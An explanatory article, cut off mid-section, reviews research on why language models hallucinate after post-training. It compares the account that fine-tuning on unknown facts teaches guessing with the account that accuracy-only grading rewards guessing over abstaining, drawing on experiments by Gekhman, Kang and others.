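# Why language models hallucinate after post-training: imitation of unknown facts and accuracy-only grading

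## What the two explanations claim

Large language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. It has become rarer since the early models, but it persists in the strongest ones. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants on 11 November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain is one body that uses the initials. None of the assistants replied that it did not know or asked where the user had seen them.

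Researchers have offered two explanations for why such errors survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

According to the imitation account, models hallucinate because they are trained to copy example answers, written by people or other models, some of which rely on facts they never learned. Suppose the training set pairs the PGGB question with the correct reply. If the model already associates the letters with the guild, it practices reporting what it knows. Otherwise, it practices producing a definite, official-sounding name for letters it doesn't recognize, and it may carry the habit over to other questions. This can happen even if every answer in the training set is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) describe this account as a common conjecture and test it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

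According to the grading account, models hallucinate because of how developers score answers. Most tests of language models use accuracy-only grading, also called binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess at PGGB with a one-in-fifty chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam where students bluff because a blank scores the same as a wrong answer. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will tend to get models that guess.

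### From text predictor to assistant

Developers begin with pretraining. They run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next. (Models work with tokens, which are often pieces of words, but nothing here depends on the difference.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of the words before it:

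p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This stage produces a base model that has learned many facts but already generates falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealized setting, that the model would generate some falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors, because there is no pattern from which to learn a fact that appears once or never, such as an obscure person's birthday.

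Pretraining also tends to leave a model calibrated, meaning that answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. If a perfectly calibrated model gives its best answer a 30% probability on each of 100 questions and answers all of them, it will be wrong about 70 times.

To avoid those 70 errors, the model has to abstain, meaning decline to answer. How sure it should be before answering depends on the scoring. The confidence threshold, written t, is the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. If an abstention earns three quarters of a point, t is 0.75. Under accuracy-only grading, t is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better than abstaining. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the company's research, calls it a common misconception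 that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. But inviting a model to abstain may not be enough. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and requested a date only if the model knew it. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and developers mostly use two methods for it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply prompts with target responses and train the model to reproduce each target word by word. SFT minimizes the same quantity as pretraining, the sum of −log p over the words of the target, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. This sum does not depend on whether the model could have found the answer by itself. Gekhman and colleagues give an example from a set of trivia questions. The target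 answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is "Hubbard County", but the base model they used, Google's PaLM 2-S, answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas and never gave the right answer in repeated trials. SFT would still raise the probability of "Hubbard County". This is an unknown example, meaning a training example whose answer the model being trained cannot produce from its own knowledge. In that trivia set, 36% of the questions were unknown to PaLM 2-S. The set is full of obscure places and people, so the share in ordinary instruction data may be quite different.

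In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own responses instead of imitating target responses. A reward scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from comparing the response with a known answer, or from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The effect on hallucination depends on how the reward ranks an abstention against a wrong answer. If both receive zero, RL does not favour the abstention.

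Distillation is training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. The simplest form is SFT with the teacher's text as the targets. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores or corrects it.

The two explanations therefore place the cause at different stages of this process. The imitation account places it in the targets of SFT and distillation, where a teacher that knows more than its student can readily supply examples containing facts the student doesn't know. The grading account places it in the reward in RL and in the choice, after training, of which model to release. Kalai and colleagues emphasize that choice. They argue that benchmark scores guide the selection of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, so developers can end up selecting for guessing even if no single training step rewards it.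 A company that used no RL at all but released whichever of ten candidate models scored highest on accuracy would still be selecting for guessing.

The two accounts also explain different things. According to the imitation account, post-training adds errors that the base model would not have made. Under the grading account, the errors originate in pretraining and persist because removing them lowers the model's score. An experiment that shows SFT creating new errors supports the imitation account but doesn't contradict the grading account's claim that older errors persist.

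### How the two ideas developed

The imitation account is the older of the two. In 2021, Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that a model trained to copy a better-informed person will guess at what that person knew and then act as though it knew it too. ("Behavior cloning" is the robotics and RL term for training on demonstrations, and SFT is an instance of it.) John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chat assistants in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often. In May 2024, Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google Research ran a controlled test in which they varied the share of fine-tuning examples containing facts the model didn't know and measured the model's accuracy.

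Three researchers then at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech set out the grading account in its present form in a preprint released on 4 September 2025. Nature published a revised version on 22 April 2026. Its new title shifted the emphasis from hallucination in general to evaluation by accuracy, and the revision included a new experiment with four frontier models.

The two lines of work have had limited contact. In the related-work section of their preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the 2024 experiments one sentence. But the two bear directly on each other on one point. Gao expected RL to push a model back towards calibration because an overconfident agent collects less reward, although he warned that a badly designed reward would cause its own problems. His expectation holds only if a confident wrong answer scores worse than an admission of ignorance, which is not the case under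 accuracy-only grading.

### Three measures under one word

Studies of hallucination measure different things. A summary that contradicts its source document is often called a hallucination, but that is a failure of faithfulness to a text. The dispute over post-training concerns false claims about the world, which researchers measure in three ways.

**Wrong answers where abstaining was possible.** The researcher asks questions, allows the model to decline, and counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names each, with a prompt that explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. The models still assigned the non-existent microbe to a category in 33.6% of about 11,400 responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct.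 It was 2.5% for the full-sized gpt-5, so larger models do not always abstain more often. Because the species do not exist, no category could be correct, and the test measures whether a model abstains separately from how much it knows. The PGGB question also belongs under this measure.

Some researchers define hallucinations as **wrong answers to questions the model used to get right**. They test what the base model knows, fine-tune it, and then ask again. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. In its example, a model learns during SFT that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and afterwards gives wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Gekhman and colleagues use the same definition and measure hallucination through accuracy on test questions. They note that a model that loses an answer may still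 hold the fact but state something else, or may have forgotten it. Their measure does not separate these two cases. It also would not separate wrong answers from a new reluctance to answer, since an "I don't know" lowers accuracy too, but this matters little in their standard comparison because the fine-tuned model answered every question.

**The share of unsupported claims** measures hallucination in long text, such as a biography or a medical explanation. According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his talk that long answers typically mix correct and incorrect statements, and that the fault may be one error in a hundred lines of code. Grading the whole answer as right or wrong would be useless, so researchers split the text into single claims and check each against a reference. If the reference doesn't support 3 of a biography's 20 claims, the share is 15%. A model can lower this share by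 learning more, but also by writing less and leaving out doubtful details.

Researchers also split text into claims to test what a model knows. This differs from the unsupported share, which tests whether claims are true. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a method that breaks the target responses used in SFT into claims and questions the base model about each one. A claim counts as known if the base model recalls it consistently. A claim can be well supported by the reference and still be unknown to the model. According to the imitation account, training on such claims causes hallucination.

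The choice of measure can reverse a result. Suppose a base model can answer 40 out of 100 questions, and two developers fine-tune it differently. Model P keeps all 40 correct answers and guesses wrongly on the other 60. Model Q gets 10 of the 40 wrong but abstains on the other 60.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 60 |
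| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of the 40 once answered correctly | 0% | 25% |

A study that counts wrong answers over all questions would find that P hallucinates six times as often as Q, while one that looks only at lost answers would find that Q hallucinates and P does not. Both would be correct, but a reader who saw only the word "hallucination" in the two abstracts would think they disagreed.

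The experiments on the two explanations count different errors. The 2024 and 2026 experiments on unknown examples mostly count lost answers, which the model knew before post-training but no longer gives. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish these errors from those caused by gaps in pretraining. The OpenAI researchers count wrong answers where the model could have abstained, whether or not it knew the right answer before. If the base models behind the three assistants had never learned what PGGB stands for, the assistants' answers would count as hallucinations in the OpenAI work but not as lost answers.

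## Copying a better-informed demonstrator: the original argument

The imitation account began as an argument about when to ask for clarification. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao considers a model that learns to copy a person with more common sense than it has. The person seldom needs to ask for clarification, so the demonstrations contain few questions. The model should ask more often than the person, but training pushes it to ask exactly as often. When the person would go ahead without asking, the model does too, but it lacks the information the person used, so it guesses and acts as confidently as the person did.

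Gao thought the worst part of the problem was that nothing in the output shows where the model guessed. Writing everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt is possible in theory but impractical, because people rely on too much unstated background, and the output would not show what was missing.

The demonstrator's advantage can also be a skill. Gao imagines a person and a model that are given the same arithmetic problems and can use a calculator for a small penalty. If the person is better at mental arithmetic, they will skip the calculator on problems that the model would get wrong without it. A model that copies the person will skip it on those problems too.

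Schulman applied the argument to factual questions. According to The Decoder, his 2023 talk "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT" described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts from its training text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a function that reads from this graph and produces words. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph almost certainly contains that fact, so the model learns to report what is in the graph. Suppose another question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the film is missing from the graph, the model learns to produce a title even when the graph doesn't contain one.

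### What an imitator learns

Gao put the mathematics in a one-line footnote:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the demonstrator's action, and h is the information that the demonstrator has and the imitator lacks. Without h, the imitator can at best match P(x), the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over the possible values of h. Sampling an action from P(x) is equivalent to sampling a value of h from the imitator's own beliefs and then acting as if the imitator had observed it.

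The same reasoning shows what SFT does to factual answers. Take a large group of questions that look alike to the model, in the sense that it has no knowledge that would tell their answers apart. Let p(y) be the share of these questions to which the demonstrator answers y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to y. The average SFT loss, also known as cross-entropy, is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

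The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every answer. Training therefore moves the model towards giving each answer as often as the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator is always right, p(y) is also the share of questions for which y is true. A model whose beliefs match those shares will then give each answer with a probability equal to its confidence in that answer. "I don't know" is also a possible y, so if the demonstrator never wrote it, the loss is lowest when the model never writes it either.

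Suppose the questions are about the birthplaces of minor poets. The model can use a poet's name, language and period to narrow the birthplace to four towns, to which it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The demonstrator looked up every birthplace and always answered correctly.

| Town | Probability that it is correct | Probability that the model states it | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
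| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The imitator never abstains, and it is right 30% of the time and wrong 70% of the time. Its average SFT loss is 1.28 (using natural logarithms), and any other answer probabilities would raise it. Moving a fifth of its probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss to 1.50. Putting 97% on town A and 1% on each of the others would raise it to 2.78, even though the imitator would then be right almost 40% of the time.

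In one sense this imitator is perfectly calibrated, since it gives town A a probability of 0.4 and town A is correct 40% of the time. The miscalibration in Gao's title is in how the model words its answer. The user sees a single answer, such as "She was born in town C", stated as fact, with no sign that the model gave it a probability of only 0.2.

Adding some abstentions to the demonstrations only partly helps. If the demonstrator failed to find 5% of the birthplaces and wrote "I don't know" for those poets, the model would learn to abstain 5% of the time, although it doesn't know where any of the poets was born. This could still be useful if the model and the demonstrator tended to lack the same facts, for instance if records of medieval poets were scarce for everyone, but SFT does nothing to make their gaps in knowledge match.

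The derivation assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible loss on new questions of the same kind. The derivation also applies to pretraining, which uses the same loss on text by people who often knew more than the model can. Gao wrote in 2021 that GPT-2 and GPT-3, neither of which was a chat assistant, already had the problem. So the derivation explains why a text predictor guesses, but it doesn't show that SFT makes the guessing worse. SFT would do so only if its answers were more confident than the text the base model would have produced, or if practice on unknown examples weakened the model's reliance on what it does know.

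### No single set of answers suits every model

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) considered what training a model on facts it doesn't know might do. He limited the argument to factual questions where the user expects a truthful answer from the model's own knowledge. He expected SFT to work well for summarizing or translating a text the user supplies, because the text contains everything the answer needs. He also excluded requests for stories, because there the user wants the model to invent.

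For such questions, Goldberg compares a model that has already learned the target answer with one that hasn't. In the first model, SFT strengthens the link between the question and the stored answer, and may lead the model to retrieve other answers in the same way. The second model might simply memorize the pair, which is harmless but not very useful, because developers want the model to handle questions outside the training set. If the second model does generalize from the example, it learns to make up answers.

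Goldberg says this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. The argument shows that a model would learn to make up facts if it generalized from examples containing facts it doesn't know. Whether a model generalizes from such examples or just memorizes them is an empirical question.

His reasoning does show that a fixed set of training targets can't be honest for every model, because whether a target is honest depends on what the model being trained has learned. For example, a large model might be able to answer 80 of 100 questions, and a small model only 50 of those 80. If a developer writes targets to suit the large model, with 80 answers and 20 abstentions, training on them teaches the small model to state facts it hasn't learned on 30 questions. Rewriting the targets to suit the small model would instead teach the large one to say "I don't know" to 30 questions it could have answered.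 Both problems arise even though every answer in both sets is true and each "I don't know" is honest for the model it was written for.

In the second half of that example, a demonstrator who knows less than the model teaches it to hold back. In Gao's version, the model gathers information it doesn't need and then ignores it, so that its decision is as poor as the person's. He thought this less dangerous than false confidence, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. The Decoder reports a similar point from Schulman, that training on incorrect answers can teach a network to withhold what it knows. The same model can both make up facts and hold back, because a demonstrator may know more than the model about one subject and less about another. Goldberg expected that an open model trained on GPT's answers would make up facts that only GPT knew, and might also decline questions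 that only the open model could have answered.

The people who write the targets could solve this by tailoring them to each model, but they usually don't know what the model knows. Goldberg treats this as the reason SFT can't be enough. It is more of a practical obstacle than he suggests, because researchers such as Gekhman and colleagues have since estimated a model's knowledge by questioning it before fine-tuning. The estimate takes extra work and goes out of date when the developer changes the base model.

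### Early objections

In the comments under Goldberg's note, one reader objected by citing OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. A chart in the paper shows models hallucinating less after SFT than before it, and more after RL than after SFT alone. The imitation account seems to predict the opposite of both results. Another reader replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that SFT led to less hallucination than RL only in the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

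A better reply is that the InstructGPT chart counts information that a model added to a text it had been given, in tasks such as summarization. Goldberg expected SFT to work for such requests, so the chart provides little evidence about factual questions that a model must answer from memory. Still, the reader also asked for direct evidence that SFT causes hallucination, and Goldberg's note contains no experiment.

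Other commenters questioned the picture of a fixed knowledge graph with a trainable function on top. They understood Schulman to be talking about small-scale fine-tuning that leaves the stored facts unchanged. Developers often adjust all of a model's parameters, in which case training on the Han Solo question could add the film to the graph. One commenter compared this with pretraining, which also teaches a model facts it didn't know. He said nobody accuses pretraining of teaching the model to lie.

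The comparison with pretraining is weak, because Gao made much the same criticism of pretraining. But the commenters were right that the original argument is incomplete, since a single training step on "Solo" can both store the title and strengthen the habit of answering without knowledge. We can't tell from Schulman's picture or Goldberg's two cases how much of each to expect, and the answer probably depends on how many times the model sees the example. The 2024 experiments were designed to measure this.

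### Schulman's remedy

According to The Decoder, Schulman divided hallucinations into two types in the talk. In the first, which he called "pattern completion behavior", the model continues in the expected form when it should stop. For example, it may fail to express doubt, accept a false premise in the question, or build on a mistake it made earlier. In the second type, the model guesses wrong.

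He thought that models could do better because, at least for simple questions, they seem able to estimate whether they know an answer. His first step was to add examples to the SFT data in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits an error. These examples teach the model that it can reply in these ways but not when to do so because, as in the poets example, they reflect the demonstrator's doubts rather than the model's.

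RL was meant to teach the model when to say "I don't know". The model answers from its own knowledge and receives a score, so it can learn which of its guesses tend to be wrong. Schulman wanted a reward that distinguishes correct, hedged, uninformative and wrong answers. Goldberg suggested a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. With illustrative scores of 1, 0 and −1, the imitator in the poets example would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points per question, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always saying "I don't know".

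Schulman, the best-known proponent of the imitation account, was already proposing a change in scoring in 2023. Kalai and colleagues later proposed a scoring rule that ranked answers in the same order, with a point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. Schulman wanted the new scoring to repair a habit that SFT had taught, whereas Kalai and colleagues want it to replace a scoring rule that they consider a cause of hallucination.

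Even with the right ordering, a model that never writes "I don't know" can't earn the reward for it, so Goldberg also recommended some SFT on abstentions before RL. The model might then abstain too much, and he considered the balance an open research question.

The reward that OpenAI was using at the time had a different weakness. According to The Decoder, it predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. That matters because a ranking alone doesn't determine whether guessing is better than abstaining. In the poets example, always naming town A would average −0.2 points if the penalty for an error were a full point, and +0.34 if it were a tenth of a point. Abstaining is better than guessing under the first penalty and worse under the second, although both rank the three outcomes in the same order. The people comparing the answers also sometimes lacked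 the information to check a claim, and Schulman said that the process relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". A reward with that bias could favour a confident wrong answer over one that admitted uncertainty.

Gao had another worry about RL after imitation. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, he noted that the standard penalty penalizes correcting overconfidence as much as any other change of the same size. He hoped for one that would penalize corrections to calibration lightly and other changes heavily, and doubted that adjusting the strength of the existing penalty would be enough.

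Goldberg also wanted to make RL affordable by removing human judges. A second model would check whether each response meant the same thing as a reference answer written by a person. Without a separate rule for abstentions, this would bring back the problem that his three-level reward was meant to solve. The second model would score "I don't know" no higher than the name of the wrong film, because neither means the same as the reference answer, "Solo".

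## Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know: the 2024 experiments

Goldberg's readers had asked for direct evidence that SFT on unknown facts makes a model hallucinate. Several research groups published the first controlled tests between March and June 2024, using models that developers have since replaced, such as Google's PaLM 2-S and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The groups first had to find out which facts a model didn't know, which Goldberg had treated as the main obstacle.

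### How SliCK sorts questions

Before any fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues asked the base model each question many times and sorted the questions by how often it answered correctly. They named this procedure SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

A base model continues text, so it may not treat a bare question as a request for an answer. The researchers therefore put four solved questions of the same kind before each question (a "4-shot" prompt). For example, before asking what Ron Konopka's occupation was, they listed four other people with their occupations. The choice of solved questions can change the answer, so they drew ten random sets for each kind of question. They collected one greedy answer from each prompt, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks words partly at random, for a total of 10 greedy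 and 160 sampled answers per question. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

| Category | Rule | Example question | Correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
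| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer of either kind is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

For the Toledo District, the model's greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only in the sampled answers.

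The exact-match rule sometimes rejects a correct answer because it is worded differently. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong, and the others were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The Unknown label was mostly accurate, since none of the fine-tuned models whose accuracy they measured by category got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

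Even so, a model that can't produce an answer may still store some information about it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to score candidate answers using the internal activations of three open models. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Some Unknown examples may therefore teach a model to retrieve a fact it already stores, so SliCK's categories are a better guide to what a model can produce than to what it has stored.

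### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a set of trivia questions generated from the public database Wikidata. They trained the model on 12 kinds of question, such as where a person was born or which label a musician records for. Every training set had 6,142 examples with the same mix of question types, and only the share of Unknown examples changed. The training and test questions shared no people, places or other entities, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

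The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then it reproduced every training answer, a point they called convergence. They also measured each model at early stopping, the epoch when it did best on a separate set of development questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

A larger share of Unknown examples led to lower test accuracy at every training length. But because the size of the training set was fixed, more Unknown examples also meant fewer Known ones (the other three categories together), which could have explained the drop. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. At early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy, so the Unknown examples had been neutral. At convergence, the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew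 with the share of Unknown examples.

The model's learning speed explains the difference. It learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones, and at early stopping it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. The harm came later, as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear model to the test accuracy after each epoch:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ 6,142) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ 6,142)

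The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). When half the training set is Unknown, it predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4.2 percentage points (8.3 × 0.5) as the model goes from learning none of those examples to learning all of them. The measured drop was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. Long training alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because 50 epochs on the reduced sets, which contained only Known examples, lowered accuracy very little. The equation alone couldn't separate the effect of Unknown examples from that of long training, since the number learned rises with training time.

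The researchers also trained models on one category at a time, again with 6,142 examples each. The table gives accuracy at early stopping, then at convergence.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
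| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

Training on Unknown examples alone did by far the most damage. At convergence, the model failed on 44% of HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had always answered correctly with greedy decoding. But its accuracy on WeaklyKnown test questions rose from 6.5% to 12.2%. The base model's greedy answer to a WeaklyKnown question is never correct, so a model that gave those greedy answers less often would improve on WeaklyKnown questions and do worse on HighlyKnown ones. The results fit the idea that training on Unknown examples makes a model rely less on what it knows, although a loss of stored facts could also explain most of the drop on HighlyKnown questions.

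The MaybeKnown examples, which the base model sometimes got wrong, were the best for training. They raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples. A developer who trained a model only on the facts it knew best would therefore make it less accurate on facts it knew less well than if they had included MaybeKnown examples.

Training on unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues had held out seven kinds, including who founded a company and who wrote a book. Accuracy on these fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds the model had trained on, such as where a town is. The researchers thought this was probably because the model had learned to give answers it had no knowledge to support. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the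 effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but attributed it mainly to new facts interfering with similar stored ones.

### Results from other models

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, because sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million runs. Other studies found the same direction of effect in other models. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared three versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on known facts, unknown facts and a mixture. The version trained on known facts did best, and the version trained on unknown facts did worst. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on true but little-known facts and saw factual accuracy fall by 5–10%. They also proved, for a theoretical setting, that the effect can arise even if the model saw every fact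 in pretraining. Training on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used facts about invented people so that they didn't have to estimate what a model knew. Each person had a birth year, death year, major and university. The researchers taught the model some of these facts through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of those facts and new ones. In one test, all the fine-tuning facts about a single attribute, such as the major, were new. The model's accuracy on the facts it had already learned about that attribute fell by more than half.

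When Dang and colleagues kept some known facts about an attribute in the training data, accuracy fell slowly until new facts outnumbered the known ones. When they removed the known facts, even a few new ones severely reduced accuracy. This suggests that a model needs some practice recalling each kind of fact, and that the overall share of unknown examples can be a misleading measure of the risk.

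Dang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and ran the key tests on three other models with up to 32 billion parameters. They normally trained for three epochs, so the harm doesn't require 50 epochs of training. They also found that after training on new facts, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer, which fits the theory of Ghosal and colleagues.

### Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know"

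If training on unknown answers causes the harm, a developer can stop training early or delete those examples. Gekhman and colleagues tested a third option, which was to keep the Unknown examples but change their target answers to "I don't know". They did this with the training set in which half the examples were Unknown.

With the original targets, the model answered every test question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. With the new targets, it answered 58.7% of the questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. *R-Tuning* (2023) had also found that models trained to refuse questions they can't answer were more accurate on the questions they did answer.

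The two accuracy figures have different denominators, so it helps to convert the results to outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Targets for Unknown examples | Measured at | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

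At early stopping, the new targets cut wrong answers from 57 to 22 per 100 test questions, but they also reduced the number of correct answers. Only 33% of the questions were Unknown, so in every 100 questions the model declined at least 8 that the base model could sometimes answer. Accuracy-only grading would therefore rank the model trained on the original targets higher, because it gave more correct answers.

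This test shows that the original targets caused the harm, because nothing else in the training data changed. But replacing them with "I don't know" removed both the practice in stating unknown facts and the new facts themselves. If learning new facts damages the model's memory of old ones, the replacement would help even if the model had never picked up a habit of guessing.

Deleting or replacing unknown examples is also easier for one-line trivia answers than for ordinary instruction data, where a single response may contain dozens of claims. Gekhman and colleagues left the problem of long responses to later work, and *Stick to What You Know* addressed it in 2026.

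### What a model does when it lacks the answer

Gekhman and colleagues mainly counted questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after, so questions it couldn't answer beforehand had almost no effect on their comparisons. Most of their experiments also don't show whether fine-tuning made the model less willing to abstain. Yet Schulman's example of the Han Solo film was about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

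Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this case directly, in work they first released in March 2024. They reasoned that a model can't learn a general rule linking unfamiliar questions to their correct answers, but it can still lower its training loss with a "blind guess", a single mixture of responses that it uses for all of them:

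P_unf = the mixture P that gives the lowest total loss, Σ L(P, sᵢ), over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the target response or reward for example i. In SFT, the best blind guess is to give each response as often as it occurs among the unfamiliar targets, for the same reason as in the poets example. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this mixture on new unfamiliar questions.

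The experiments tested the prediction mainly on Llama 2 7B, with supporting runs on Mistral 7B, and used two sets of questions. For TriviaQA, which has short answers, the researchers sampled 12 answers per question from the base model and called a question unfamiliar if more than 6 were wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, they called a question unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Both definitions are looser than SliCK's Unknown category, because the base model may sometimes get an unfamiliar question right.

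In the MMLU experiment, half the training questions were familiar and half were unfamiliar. One model trained on target answers spread evenly over the four letters. A second model trained on the same even spread for familiar questions, but its targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter and the second's towards 50% B and 50% C. The second model did this even when the correct answer was A or D, so it was reproducing the targets it had seen for unfamiliar training questions.

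For TriviaQA, they compared three sets of targets:

- All questions had their correct answers. The model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the target. The model increasingly said "I don't know" as the questions became less familiar.
- A random selection of questions had "I don't know" as the target, with the same number of abstentions as in the second set. The model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

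The random set supports the earlier argument that abstentions in the training data have to be paired with questions that the model being trained can't answer.

These experiments vary how a model is trained to answer unfamiliar questions, then test it on other unfamiliar questions. This tests the imitation account more directly than measuring a drop in accuracy does. A general loss of stored facts could make a model less accurate, but it wouldn't explain why one model's answers shift towards B and C while another's are spread evenly. However, Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, so their results show that SFT shapes how a model responds when it lacks the answer, but not that SFT makes the model guess more often than its base model did.

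### The same prediction under reinforcement learning

The blind guess should also depend on the reward in RL. Kang and colleagues first used SFT to get each model to abstain some of the time, so that there would be abstentions to score during RL. They then ran RL under each of two scoring rules. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, while the second gave 0.

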